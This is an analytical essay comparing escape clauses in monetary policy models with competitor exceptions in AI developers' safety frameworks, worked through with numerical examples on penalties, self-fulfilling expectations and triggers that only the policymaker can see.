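# Escape clauses in monetary policy and competitor exceptions in AI safety frameworks

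## What is an escape clause, and why would the maker of a rule want one?

An escape clause is a provision, written in advance, that specifies when the maker of a rule may set it aside, and usually how. Economists have studied such clauses mostly in monetary policy, where governments and central banks commit to a fixed exchange rate or a limit on inflation and then face a crisis in which keeping that commitment does harm. Since 2023, some developers of advanced AI have written comparable provisions into their policies for limiting the dangers of their own models.

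In the European Monetary System around 1990, for example, member governments held their currencies at agreed rates against one another but kept the freedom to "realign" (change those rates) in periods of stress. A member with high unemployment had a reason to realign, because a cheaper currency raises prices at home, so wages already agreed buy less and firms can afford to hire. *Destabilizing Effects of Exchange-Rate Escape Clauses* (Obstfeld, 1991) grouped realignment with suspending a gold standard and overshooting a target for money growth, two other departures that governments make in a crisis.

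The AI case is more recent. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, adopted a policy in September 2023 of pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. In February 2026 the company rewrote the policy and dropped the unconditional pledge. One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

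### Time inconsistency

Both cases have the structure of a problem economists call time inconsistency, in which the best policy to announce today is no longer the one its maker wants to carry out tomorrow. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the example of a flood plain. Suppose society would be better off with no houses on the plain, but once houses stand there, the sensible thing is to build dams and levees. The government announces that it will build none. If people believed this, nobody would settle there. But people expect the government to protect the houses once they exist, so they build them, and the government then builds the dams and levees. Each of the government's decisions is sensible when it is made, but the outcome is worse than if a law had banned building on the plain.

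Monetary policy has much the same problem. Workers and employers agree on wages before they know what prices will do. When the government promises low inflation, workers settle for modest raises. The government can then gain by breaking its promise. If prices rise faster than the wage agreements allowed for, labour becomes cheaper in real terms, so firms hire more people and unemployment falls for a while. Workers can see this coming too, so they demand raises large enough to cover the inflation they expect, and the government must then produce that inflation just to keep unemployment where it was. Kydland and Prescott concluded that a government choosing the best policy at each moment gets too much inflation and no less unemployment than it would have had with stable prices.

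A policymaker need not be foolish or dishonest to be tempted by surprise inflation. Barro and Gordon (1983) explain in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy* that income taxes, unemployment benefits and the like hold employment below the level the public would prefer, so a surprise that raises employment does some real good. Surprise inflation also reduces the real value of government debt. American public debt was about $1 trillion in 1981, so each percentage point of unexpected inflation cut its real value by roughly $10 billion, somewhat more than the $8 billion the government raised that year by creating money.

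Barro and Gordon ranked three possible outcomes. The best is for the government to promise low inflation, have everyone believe it, and then break the promise. The second best is to keep the promise, and the worst is to have no promise that anyone believes. The government can't keep fooling people who understand its incentives, so trying for the best outcome tends to leave it without a believable promise.

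A government might keep its word to protect its reputation. In Barro and Gordon's example, if a government cheats this year, the public expects high inflation next year. Because the gain from cheating comes now and the punishment comes later, this deterrent is not quite enough to support a promise of zero inflation, but it can support a promise of inflation lower than the public would otherwise expect. The deterrent is weakest when a government cares least about the future, such as during a war, the example Barro and Gordon give.

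This argument changed an older debate about rules versus discretion (choosing policy afresh each time, with no binding rule). Milton Friedman had defended rules by arguing that policymakers know too little about when and how strongly their actions take effect. Kydland and Prescott's case holds even for a policymaker who knows all of that and wants only what the public wants. People base today's decisions partly on the policy they expect tomorrow, but nothing makes tomorrow's policymaker take that effect into account. Barro and Gordon (1981), in *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural-Rate Model*, therefore treated discretion as a kind of rule that gives no guarantees about what the government will do.

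A rule is valuable because it guarantees how its maker will act. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines a commitment as an actor binding itself so that going back on its word is either impossible or would leave it worse off. It calls the commitment credible if others believe the actor will follow through. A published promise that its maker can drop without consequence does not meet the definition of a commitment, even if the maker was sincere when publishing it.

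### What a rigid rule gives up

A rule with no exceptions would keep the government from cheating on the wage bargain by devaluing after wages are set, so workers would have no reason to demand higher wages in anticipation. But it would also keep the government from responding to unforeseen shocks. In Obstfeld's model, a shock hits employment after workers and employers have fixed wages. A government that is free to let its currency fall can offset part of the effect on employment, while an irrevocably fixed exchange rate leaves employment to bear the full effect.

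Obstfeld found no general answer to whether discretion or a rigid rule is worse. Discretion leads to persistent inflation and a rigid rule leads to deeper slumps, so the comparison depends on how large the shocks are, how strong the temptation to inflate is and how much people dislike inflation. With an escape clause, a country tries to get most of the benefits of both by holding its exchange rate through ordinary troubles and acting freely in extreme ones. The event or finding that permits the departure is the trigger, and the formal act of using the clause is its invocation.

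The clause does harm even in years when nobody uses it, because workers know that the government may devalue in a bad year and take this into account when they bargain over wages in good years. A clause that is too easy to use therefore brings back some of the inflation that the rule was meant to end. The formal models of escape clauses center on this trade-off between flexibility and inflation.

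### Safety frameworks and the pressure to loosen them

A safety framework is a developer's published policy linking dangerous AI capabilities to the safeguards they require. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for such capabilities, sketched the idea in September 2023 in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*. METR argued that if a model could guide a would-be terrorist through the laboratory work for a biological weapon, its developer would need reliable restrictions and monitoring before letting anyone use it. The developer would also need security strong enough to stop thieves from copying the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. Until it had that security, it should build no more models with the same ability.

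A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a framework calls for stronger safeguards. It has force because the developer promises to delay release or training if those safeguards are missing. Twelve companies had published frameworks by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All twelve described safeguards for models in use, but only nine set capability thresholds, nine gave conditions for holding back a release, and eight gave conditions for halting development. Microsoft, for example, promised to pause both development and deployment if it found a risk it could not sufficiently reduce. Anthropic was included in all of these counts because of a policy it has since replaced. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, but they still set their own thresholds.

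A promise to delay brings benefits before it has to be kept. Anthropic (2026) credited its first policy with pushing its own staff to build better safeguards and with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that many recruits had joined because of one responsible practice or another. The promise becomes hard to keep later, when a model crosses a threshold before the safeguards are ready and a competitor is close behind. By then the staff have joined and the rivals have published their own frameworks, much as the workers in the monetary case have already signed their contracts.

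A developer's competitors are usually close behind. In November 2026, Anthropic put off training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei called the delay "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart (ABC News, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists the same competitive pressure as a market failure. Firms that invest heavily in reducing risk may lose ground to firms that put speed first, while third parties bear much of the harm from a carelessly developed model.

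*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some experimental evidence too. Participants in a simplified race chose between safe and unsafe development. They responded to their opponent's last move, and those who had fallen behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. This suggests that being behind changes behaviour in a way that general appetite for risk does not explain. But the players had no boards, lawyers or regulators, so we can't infer from this how often real developers would choose the unsafe option when behind.

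Investors do not always add to the pressure, and it may sometimes be weaker than developers fear. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day it announced its delay. But that was one day's trading, less than two weeks after the company's stock market debut, and the company had chosen the delay and could bear it.

Like the government in the wage story, a developer seems tempted to drop a promise once it has collected the benefits. But developers also give a reason for dropping it that the government didn't have. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since July, argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the world could end up less safe than if nobody had paused. (The company added that this situation had not yet arisen.) If that is right,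 keeping the promise would be a mistake as well as a sacrifice. But a developer that only wanted to keep up with its competitors would give the same reason, and an outsider would have a hard time telling which motive was the real one.

A competitor exception is an escape clause triggered when another developer goes ahead without comparable safeguards. METR proposed one in 2023, in the document that introduced AI safety frameworks, because it worried that cautious developers would slow down while incautious ones rushed forward.

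Arguments for such exceptions often rely on marginal risk, the risk a model adds to that already posed by other developers' models. Suppose a rival's public model already gives real help to someone building a biological weapon. A second model with the same ability may add little to an already great danger. Its absolute risk includes everything it could do, even if the rival's model could do the same. The distinction is sound, but several developers can make the argument at once, each pointing to the others, so that each model's marginal risk looks small while the total risk stays high. Anthropic's policy partly addresses this by committing the company to acknowledge when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if its marginal risk is small.

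### Exception, override and amendment

A rule can be loosened by an exception, an override or an amendment, and the differences matter to anyone who has relied on the rule. An exception is a temporary departure on terms written in advance, as when a member of the European Monetary System realigned its currency in a period of stress. In an override, an outside authority sets aside the judgement of the body that normally applies the rule. The Bank of England Act 1998, for example, allows the Treasury to give the Bank directions on monetary policy in extreme economic circumstances. An amendment changes the rule itself, as when Anthropic, in February 2026, replaced its pledge to pause.

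With an exception, people know the terms before they rely on the rule and can expect the rule to return after the emergency, whereas an amendment gives them no reason to expect its return. Amendment is also the easiest of these routes for an AI developer because, as *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out, developers write their own commitments, choose the criteria for judging them and revise them unilaterally. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that helps choose the company's directors. The company must publish the new version by the day it takes effect. When amending is that simple, even a strict escape clause may not restrain a developer, which can rewrite the policy if it cannot meet the clause's conditions.

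Whether an exception restrains its user depends a good deal on the cost of invocation, which is the political, reputational or legal penalty for using it. Obstfeld argued that the penalty has to fall on the policymaker personally, through lost political capital or even a salary cut, because a policymaker who loses nothing will depart from the rule whenever it suits them. But if the penalty is too high, nobody will use the clause even in the emergency it was written for. METR's proposed exception imposed a personal penalty of this kind by requiring a developer that used it to tell its employees, its board and the state authorities that it was invoking the clause and that its own work was no longer safe.

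## When does a rule with an escape clause beat both a rigid rule and free judgement?

The right penalty for using an escape clause depends on what the policymaker gains from using it, both in ordinary years and in terrible ones. A model small enough to work through by hand quantifies both gains. In this model, an escape clause does better than either a rigid rule or discretion if the worst shocks are large compared with the everyday temptation to inflate. The penalty must also be larger than the gain from cheating in a normal year but smaller than the gain from acting in an emergency.

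### The model

Suppose a government's loss in any year is

π² + (y − k)².

Here π is inflation, y is output minus its normal level, and k is how far above normal the government would like output to be. The taxes and benefits that Barro and Gordon described make k positive. Because the misses are squared, a miss twice as large hurts four times as much.

Output follows

y = π − πᵉ + u,

where πᵉ is the inflation that workers and employers expected when they agreed on wages. Only unexpected inflation moves output, because wages already allow for the rest. The last term, u, is a supply shock, such as a jump in the price of oil (negative) or an unusually good harvest (positive), and it averages zero over time.

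*The Ultimate Determinants of Central Bank Independence* (Eijffinger and Schaling, 1995) sets out the order of events in four stages: workers and employers sign wage contracts, the shock arrives, the central bank sees the shock and responds, and firms decide how many people to employ. The policymaker can help only because it moves after the shock, when wages can no longer adjust, but this also allows it to cheat.

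### Three ways to run policy

Under discretion, the policymaker takes πᵉ as given, because the contracts already exist. Its loss is then π² + (π − πᵉ + u − k)², and it raises inflation until the harm from a little more inflation equals the good from a little more output. That happens at

π = (k + πᵉ − u)/2.

Workers can do this calculation too. Since shocks average zero, they expect πᵉ = (k + πᵉ)/2, and the only solution is πᵉ = k. Actual inflation is therefore k − u/2 and output is u/2. The policymaker absorbs half of every shock, which is useful, but inflation averages k without raising average output above normal.

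Under a rigid rule of zero inflation, people expect zero and get it. Output then takes the full force of u.

The third possibility is a policymaker that binds itself in advance to π = −u/2, the same response to shocks as under discretion but without the useless k. No other policy in the model gives a lower expected loss, but the promise is hard to believe. If k is 1 and no shock arrives, the policymaker has promised zero inflation but can cut its loss from 1 to 0.5 by choosing inflation of 0.5.

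Let k = 1, and let u be 0 with probability 0.9, +4 with probability 0.05 and −4 with probability 0.05. The table compares these three policies with a fourth, an escape clause that the policymaker uses only when u is +4 or −4.

| Policy | Expected inflation | Loss, ordinary year (u = 0) | Loss, slump (u = −4) | Loss, boom (u = +4) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-inflation rule | 0 | 1 | 25 | 9 | 2.6 |
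| Discretion | 1 | 2 | 18 | 2 | 2.8 |
| Rule with escape clause | 0.05 | 1.11 | 12.76 | 4.34 | 1.85 |
| Ideal commitment | 0 | 1 | 13 | 5 | 1.8 |

The rigid rule is slightly better than discretion here, but only because of the numbers chosen. If the extreme shocks were 5 instead of 4, discretion would have the lower expected loss, at 3.25 against 3.5. The rare slumps and booms account for nearly two-thirds of the rule's expected loss. Discretion has nearly two-thirds of its expected loss in the ordinary years, which are nine out of ten. Haubrich and Ritter (1995), in *Dynamic Commitment and Incomplete Policy Rules*, make the same comparison year by year and find discretion better only when the shock is large, which with the weights used here means more than about 1.4 in either direction. This suggests keeping the rule for small shocks and using discretion for large ones.

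### What the possibility of escape costs

With the escape clause, inflation is zero in ordinary years. In the extreme states the policymaker chooses freely, so inflation is (1 + πᵉ − u)/2. The boom and the slump are equally likely and their shocks cancel, which leaves average inflation in those states at (1 + πᵉ)/2. Since the two states together have a probability of 0.1, people expect

πᵉ = 0.1 × (1 + πᵉ)/2,

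which comes to about 0.05.

Wages therefore rise a little faster than prices in every ordinary year, output is 0.05 below normal, and the loss increases from 1 to 1.11. The possibility of escape causes this harm, which in this example is small compared with the benefit. The clause cuts the loss in a slump from 25 to under 13 and closes more than nine-tenths of the gap between the rigid rule and ideal commitment.

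With these probabilities, the clause beats the rigid rule only if the extreme shocks are bigger than about 1.03 times k. A government with a very strong taste for surprise inflation that faces only mild shocks should therefore keep the rigid rule. The clause beats discretion for any positive k, because it gives the same help in a crisis with less expected inflation.

Obstfeld gives a general way to decide which shocks justify breaking the rule. Allowing departures for slightly smaller shocks improves the response to those shocks, but it also changes what people expect in every state, including calm ones. The best cutoff is where the extra benefit equals the extra harm. He notes that any such cutoff is itself time-inconsistent, because a policymaker told to use discretion only in emergencies would rather use it every year, so the escape clause needs enforcing just as the rule did.

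### How much should invocation cost?

A penalty for invoking the escape clause can enforce the rule. Suppose the policymaker incurs a fixed penalty c whenever inflation departs from zero. In an ordinary year, with expected inflation πᵉ at 0.05, the policymaker's loss is 1.11 under the rule and 0.55 if it cheats. The penalty c therefore has to exceed the gain from cheating, which is about 0.55.

In the boom, the rule would give a loss of 8.69 and discretion gives 4.34, so the gain from acting is about 4.3. In the slump the gain is about 12.8. If c is less than 4.3, the policymaker will act in both emergencies. Any cost between 0.55 and 4.3 therefore supports the outcome in the table. (Near the bottom of that range, a public that expected cheating could still push the policymaker into it.)

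Costs outside the range raise the expected loss in different ways. At a cost of 0.3, the policymaker breaks the rule every year, and the expected loss returns to 2.8. At a cost of 6, the policymaker uses the clause in slumps but not in booms. Expected inflation then rises to 0.13, because low inflation in boom years no longer offsets high inflation in slump years. The expected loss is 2.22, which is still lower than under the rigid rule. At a cost of 20, the policymaker never uses the clause, and the expected loss is 2.6.

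So in this example it is safer to set the penalty for using the escape clause too high than too low, because at worst the result is the same as under the rigid rule. That depends on the rigid rule being better than discretion. With shocks of 5, a penalty so high that nobody ever used the clause would leave society with the rigid rule, which is then the worst of the available policies.

The boom sets the upper limit because a government that always wants extra output has less reason to fight a boom than a slump. Obstfeld's model allows for this by giving the policymaker separate costs for devaluing and revaluing the currency. In the example, the cost of raising inflation could then range from 0.55 to 12.8, and the cost of lowering it from 0 to 4.3. Separate costs matter more when the shocks are smaller. If the extreme shocks were 2, the clause would still be worth having, but the gain from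 acting in a boom would be only 0.45, so no single cost could stop cheating in ordinary years and still permit action in the boom.

A fixed penalty for using the escape clause is attractive in practice because nobody has to define an emergency or prove that one has happened. The policymaker decides whether the benefit of responding to each shock outweighs the penalty. But this works only if the policymaker weighs the benefits roughly as society does.

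### Flood and Isard: rules for what people understand

Even if ideal commitment is best, it requires writing down the full response to every shock and punishing any departure from it. Flood and Isard (1988) argue in *Monetary Policy Strategies* that nobody knows enough to specify all those responses. Central banks have seen recurring events often enough to learn a good response and put it into a rule, but wars, commodity-price shocks, market panics and what they call "horizon-expanding inventions" are too rare for that. For example, economists broadly agreed in advance on how to respond to a stock market collapse like the one in October 1987, but nobody could say with much confidence how much money to leave in the system once prices had steadied.

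Flood and Isard say that society would lose nothing by forbidding discretion altogether if every shock were well understood and visible to all. Their case for an escape clause therefore depends on ignorance. They would keep the simple rule for what people understand and allow discretion only for large shocks that people don't understand.

Their model is the one above with an adjustable weight on inflation. It also includes noise between money growth and inflation, which they drop for the mixed strategy. They assume that society can easily check whether the central bank followed the rule, that the shocks are symmetric around zero, and that the bank is penalized for overriding the rule, perhaps by "reduced bonuses or endless Congressional testimony". They also assume that this penalty is not a loss to society as a whole, but that matters little in the worked example. Even if society bore the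 full penalty of 4.3 in each emergency, the expected loss would rise from 1.85 to 2.28, still less than 2.6.

Let q be the probability that the shock is small enough for the rule to hold. With equal weights on inflation and output, expected inflation is (1 − q)k/(1 + q), which gives 0.05 when q is 0.9 and k is 1. Flood and Isard then find the best q when the shock is equally likely to fall anywhere between −U and U. It lies between zero and one whenever k is smaller than U, so a mixture of rule and discretion then beats either alone. If k is large or U is small, the rigid rule is best.

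With k = 1 and U = 4, the best q in their formula is about 0.37, so the bank would follow the rule in little more than a third of years. It would override the rule for any shock bigger than about 1.5, and most shocks are bigger than that when they are spread evenly up to 4. The familiar idea of an escape clause as something used once in a generation therefore depends on large shocks being rare. Where they are common, the best policy in the model has so many exceptions that few people would call it a rule.

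Flood and Isard admit to an "uneasy tension" in their argument. They say the shocks are too poorly understood for anyone to know their probabilities, but they assign probabilities anyway to do the calculation. I think it would be fair to take the calculation as proof that a mixed strategy can beat both a rigid rule and free judgement, but not as a method for setting the threshold. They say society may have to find the right penalty by experiment.

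Flood and Isard also warn that the result does not justify announcing a rule without taking it seriously, as they thought some countries had done. Many central banks at the time expressed their targets for money growth as ranges, switched from one measure of money to another, or pursued several targets that were hard to hit together. When a rule is that vague, nobody can tell when the bank has departed from it, so nobody can penalise the bank for departing. Flood and Isard see allowing exceptions as a reason to define the ordinary rule more precisely.

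### Rogoff's conservative central banker

Society can choose a different kind of policymaker instead of imposing a rule. *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (Rogoff, 1985) showed that society can gain by appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than society does and giving that person full discretion. Workers know the banker's tastes, so they expect lower inflation and settle for smaller raises.

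A central banker who puts three times society's weight on inflation minimises 3π² + (y − k)². In the worked example, this banker chooses π = (1 + πᵉ − u)/4, and expected inflation falls from 1 to one-third. But the banker responds too weakly to shocks. In the slump, output falls by 3, compared with 2 under ordinary discretion. The expected loss is 2.11, which is lower than under the rigid rule or discretion but higher than under the escape clause.

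Rogoff proved that the best banker puts a large but finite weight on inflation, and a weight of three is close to the best in this example. Eijffinger and Schaling explain the proof by separating the harm from average inflation and the harm from badly handled shocks. Raising the weight from society's own to three reduces the harm from average inflation by 0.89 and increases the harm from shocks by only 0.2. Moving from three to a banker who cares only about inflation reduces the harm from average inflation by another 0.11 but increases the harm from shocks by 0.6. They also show that the best banker is less conservative when shocks are more variable, and more conservative when the natural rate of unemployment is high.

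Rogoff's idea became one of the standard arguments for making central banks independent. Dziuda and Pflueger (2026) describe it as the ideal behind many countries' decision to delegate monetary policy, and add that the success of central bank independence now appears to be under threat. In a newer model, where the central bank has to build a reputation with the public, Martínez-Bruera (2026) finds that delegating to a conservative banker closely approximates the best policy.

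Flood and Isard would appoint a policymaker whose preferences are close to society's, because that person has to judge when an emergency is bad enough to justify breaking the rule. They would rely on the rule and the penalty to hold inflation down. A conservative banker would keep to the rule through some slumps in which society would rather break it.

*Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts* proposes an alternative to both, which is to leave the banker's weights alone and lower the inflation target by exactly the amount of the inflation bias. In the worked example, the government would tell the bank to aim for inflation of −1. The bank's temptation to inflate would then bring average inflation up to zero, and the bank would respond to shocks exactly as society wants. The expected loss would be 1.8, the same as under ideal commitment, so in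 theory no escape clause could do better.

This is a serious objection to the claim that a clause is needed at all, but it relies on demanding conditions. Whoever sets the target has to know k. The bank has to pursue, year after year, a target that everyone knows is not the one society wants, and the government has to leave that target alone when a slump makes a higher one attractive. The result also depends on unemployment not persisting from one year to the next.

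### Lohmann's override

In Lohmann's (1992) model, the government appoints a conservative central banker but keeps the power to overrule the banker's decision at a cost. Lossani, Natale and Tirelli (1996), in *Macroeconomics and Politics Revisited*, restate the model to study elections and call the arrangement "partial independence". The cost has to be positive and finite. If overruling were free, the government would in effect run monetary policy itself, with full discretion. If the cost were infinite, the government would never overrule the banker, as in Rogoff's model.

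After seeing the shock, the banker works out their own preferred inflation rate and the rate the government would choose if it took over. The banker then sets a rate, knowing that the government will overrule it only if the gain from switching to the government's preferred rate exceeds the loss from overruling.

When a shock is small, the banker's and the government's preferred rates are close together. The government would lose more than it gained by overruling the banker, so the banker sets his or her preferred rate. When a shock is large, the two rates are far apart, and the government would overrule a banker who did the same. The banker therefore moves towards the government's rate, but only far enough that the government would gain nothing by stepping in.

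Suppose the banker in the worked example again puts a weight of three on inflation, and the government loses 0.5 if it overrules the banker. People expect inflation of about 0.38. In an ordinary year the banker chooses 0.34, and the government would prefer 0.69. The government would gain only 0.24 from the change, less than it would lose by overruling, so it leaves the banker alone.

In the slump, the banker would like inflation of 1.34 and the government would like 2.69. This time, accepting 1.34 would add 3.6 to the government's loss, far more than the 0.5 that overruling would add. The banker therefore raises inflation to 2.19. The government then loses 14.97 if it accepts the decision and the same if it overrules (14.47 plus 0.5), so it has no reason to overrule. Output falls by about 2.2, compared with 3 under the same banker with no override. The expected loss drops from 2.11 to 2.02.

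The banker, who hates inflation, gives way because an override would bring inflation of 2.69 instead of 2.19. As long as the banker knows the size of the shock and the government's cost of overriding, some concession is always better for the banker than being overruled. The government therefore never uses the override in the model's equilibrium, even though the threat of it changes policy in every extreme state. Debelle and Fischer's *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be* describes the result as a proportionately stronger response to large disturbances than to small ones.

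In Lohmann's model, the government's power to override the central banker has an effect even if it is never used, so a record without overrides doesn't show that the power did nothing. An override in the model can only come from a mistake, such as the banker underestimating how far the government will go, so not every override in real life is proof that the arrangement worked as designed.

The override also makes it safer to appoint a strict banker. A banker who cared only about inflation would produce an expected loss of 2.6 if left alone, the same as the rigid rule. If the government could overrule that banker by accepting an additional loss of 0.56, the expected loss would fall to 1.91, and the government would never have to use the override. The escape clause still does slightly better because a policymaker who invokes it responds to the emergency in full, while Lohmann's banker concedes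 only enough to avoid being overruled.

The evidence for Lohmann's account is suggestive at best. Lossani and colleagues point to research on the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, in which political pressure grows in bad economic times and the bank otherwise acts independently. The model predicts this pattern, but politicians who couldn't overrule the bank would also complain more in a recession. Cukierman built on Lohmann's model in 1994 to predict which countries would give their central banks more independence, and De Haan and Van 't Hag tested the predictions and rejected them. Eijffinger and Schaling think this was a poor test because it measured how strongly the law commits a bank to stable prices, whereas independence in Lohmann's sense is how much politicians lose by overruling the bank.

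Rogoff's model doesn't fit all the data either. It implies that countries with stricter central banks should have steadier prices and less steady output, provided they face similar shocks. Debelle and Fischer found that industrialised countries with more variable inflation from 1960 to 1992 also tended to have more variable growth, although the relationship isn't statistically significant without Greece. They suspect this is because some countries had bigger shocks or less capable policymakers. They also found that output losses in recessions were larger where central banks were more independent, which is closer to what Rogoff's model predicts.

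### The shock comes from outside

In the models of Obstfeld, Flood and Isard, and Lohmann (as Lossani and colleagues restate hers), the shock u is a random number with an average of zero, and the policymaker cannot make it larger or more frequent. Obstfeld also assumes that one year's shock doesn't help predict the next. He notes that if bad years tended to follow bad years, wages would respond to the last shock and the best thresholds would generally shift with it.

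The models are also static, because society chooses its arrangement once, before it knows what sort of year it is in. Haubrich and Ritter ask what happens if a government can delay committing to a rule. In their numerical example, a permanent rule is better than permanent discretion whatever the current shock, yet a government that can always commit next year prefers to wait about 30 per cent of the time. Waiting becomes more attractive as the current shock gets larger and the future more uncertain. The same logic makes governments slow to abandon a rule they already have. A government in a crisis is therefore a poor judge of whether to adopt a rule, which is a reason to write both the rule and its exceptions in calmer times.

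The most important assumption is that the shock comes from outside. The worked example sets the combined probability of the extreme states at 0.1. Suppose instead that the policymaker could help to cause them, or could pass off ordinary years as extreme ones. Let p be the probability of an extreme state, still split evenly between boom and slump. Expected inflation with the escape clause is p/(2 − p), which is 0.05 when p is 0.1 and 0.33 when p is 0.5. When p is 1, expected inflation is 1, the same as under discretion.

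In practice, shocks are not always pure luck, even in monetary policy. Flood and Isard include wars in their list of rare events, and governments sometimes start wars. Debelle and Fischer write of "self-inflicted" shocks, such as erratic government spending, and think that countries with independent central banks probably suffer fewer of them because their governments are more disciplined. A central bank has little control over the price of oil, so it is reasonable to treat an oil shock as luck. That assumption is weaker for a market panic that the bank's own earlier decisions helped to cause, and in that case the calculation above makes the escape clause look better than it is.

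## How can an escape clause undo the rule it belongs to?

An escape clause can undo its rule even when every shock comes from outside. If people expect the policymaker to use the clause often enough, using it may become the least bad choice. The clause may also depend on an emergency that only the policymaker can see, so nobody else can tell a real emergency from an excuse.

### Expecting the escape brings it about

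In the worked example, the policymaker wants output to be 1 above normal, and a slump or boom of size 4 occurs in one year out of ten. Suppose invoking the escape clause has a cost of 1.

If people expect the policymaker to use the clause only in slumps and booms, they allow for inflation of about 0.05 when they agree on wages. A penalty of 1 is then enough to stop the policymaker from breaking the rule in an ordinary year, but not in a slump or a boom. People's expectations are therefore correct, and nobody has a reason to change their behaviour. The expected loss is 1.85, or 1.95 if the penalty counts as a loss to society.

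Now suppose people expect the policymaker to use the clause every year, so they allow for inflation of 1. In an ordinary year, keeping inflation at zero would leave wages too high for firms to hire as many people as usual. Output would be 1 below normal, and the policymaker's loss would be 4. Letting inflation rise to 1 would keep output normal and reduce the loss to 2, plus the penalty of 1. The policymaker therefore breaks the rule. It also does so in slumps and booms, so people are right again. The expected loss is now 3.8, compared with 2.6 under the rigid rule. Even without the penalty, it would be 2.8, still worse than having no clause.

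The shocks, the penalty and the policymaker's preferences are the same in both cases, and only the public's expectations differ. When expected inflation is above about 0.41, the policymaker would rather accept the penalty than keep the rule in an ordinary year.

A larger penalty for invoking the clause can remove the bad outcome. With a penalty of 3, a policymaker facing expected inflation of 1 would keep the rule in an ordinary year, because breaking it would gain only 2. The public's expectation would then be wrong, so only the good outcome remains, with an expected loss of about 2.15 including the penalty. That loss is 0.2 higher than in the good outcome with a penalty of 1, but society no longer risks a loss of 3.8. Any penalty between about 2.2 and 4.1 has this effect.

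Such a range doesn't always exist. If the slumps and booms are of size 3 instead of 4, the policymaker will act in both only if the cost is below about 1.9, but the bad outcome remains possible at any cost up to about 2.1. In that outcome, the policymaker breaks the rule in ordinary years and slumps but no longer thinks fighting booms is worth the cost. People then expect inflation of 1.05, slightly more than under full discretion. Society could rule this out with a cost above 2.1, but the policymaker would then stop using the clause in booms.

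### Obstfeld's fixed exchange rates

Obstfeld found the same problem in fixed exchange rates in his 1991 paper, published in final form in 1997. If workers expect the government to devalue, they ask for higher wages to make up for more expensive imports. Those wages make the country's firms less competitive, so holding the exchange rate now means more unemployment. A government that cares enough about jobs will then devalue for a smaller shock than it had planned to, as the workers expected.

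Obstfeld worked through four numerical cases in which the government could devalue its currency after a large shock but never raise its value. He varied the government's temptation (how far employment normally falls short of the level the government wants) and its willingness to accommodate (how much of any shortfall it offsets by devaluing). In each case he set the penalty for devaluing at the level that allows the best outcome. He measured losses by how much more variable the shocks would have to be to do equal harm to a government that could commit itself perfectly.

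| Temptation | Share of shortfall offset | Loss in the best outcome | Loss in other possible outcomes | Loss with an irrevocably fixed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75% | 50% | 26% | none | 41% |
| 0.75% | 90% | 137% | 150% | 216% |
| 1.5% | 90% | 190% | 265% | 216% |
| 1.5% | 75% | 87% | 240% and 329% | 100% |

If the temptation is small and the government offsets only half of any shortfall, the right penalty leads only to the best outcome. If the government offsets more, a second outcome also becomes possible, but it is still better than a fixed rate. Doubling the temptation makes this second outcome worse than a fixed rate.

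The last row is the most worrying because more bad outcomes are possible, even though its government is less accommodating than the one above it. In the best outcome, people expect the currency to lose 0.39 per cent of its value per period, and the government devalues about 13 per cent of the time. In the worst, they expect a loss of 4.4 per cent, and wages rise so much that the government nearly always devalues. That is almost as bad as having no rule, under which the currency would lose 4.5 per cent per period.

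Obstfeld tried to judge whether real governments are this accommodating. He considered a policymaker who would accept three years of unemployment at 2 points above normal to cut inflation permanently from 1 per cent to zero. In his model, even this apparently strong aversion to inflation implies offsetting about 73 per cent of a shortfall, close to the figure in the last row, if the policymaker has no temptation to create surprise inflation. With a temptation of 1 per cent, accepting the same trade-off implies offsetting only about 50 per cent. The bad outcomes are therefore plausible, but the calculation doesn't show that they are common.

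Obstfeld suggested Italy in 1989 as a real-life case. The country belonged to the European Monetary System and had 12 per cent unemployment, against a European Community average of 9.6 per cent. Its labour costs per unit of output rose by 6.3 per cent, compared with 2.6 per cent across the Community, and its three-month interest rate was 12.7 per cent when Germany's was 7.1 per cent. The model predicts this pattern for a country that holds its exchange rate while everyone expects a devaluation. Obstfeld acknowledged that Italy's large public debt could also explain part of the pattern.

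He concluded that the right penalty is "necessary, but not sufficient" for a good outcome. A more elaborate penalty, such as one that rises with the size of the devaluation, would help only if its designers knew the economy in great detail. Society is unlikely to know even the right simple penalty, which makes an irrevocably fixed rate look better.

### A trigger that only the policymaker can see

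Instead of relying on a penalty, society could write down what counts as an emergency and forbid the policymaker from departing from the rule at any other time. This works only if someone other than the policymaker can check whether the emergency is real.

In *Monetary Policy Games and the Role of Private Information* (1984, final version published in 1985), Canzoneri describes what happens if nobody can check a central bank's reason for missing its target. Suppose the money supply grows faster than the Federal Reserve's target. The Fed explains that people want to hold more money than usual, so it has to supply more to keep prices steady. Its critics reply that it is creating inflation to raise employment. They can't check the Fed's explanation because it rests on the Fed's own forecast of the demand for money, which Canzoneri treats as private information, and a dishonest central bank would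 give the same explanation as an honest one.

If there were no penalty and no one could check whether there was a slump, the policymaker in the worked example would claim one every year, and the result would be the same as under discretion.

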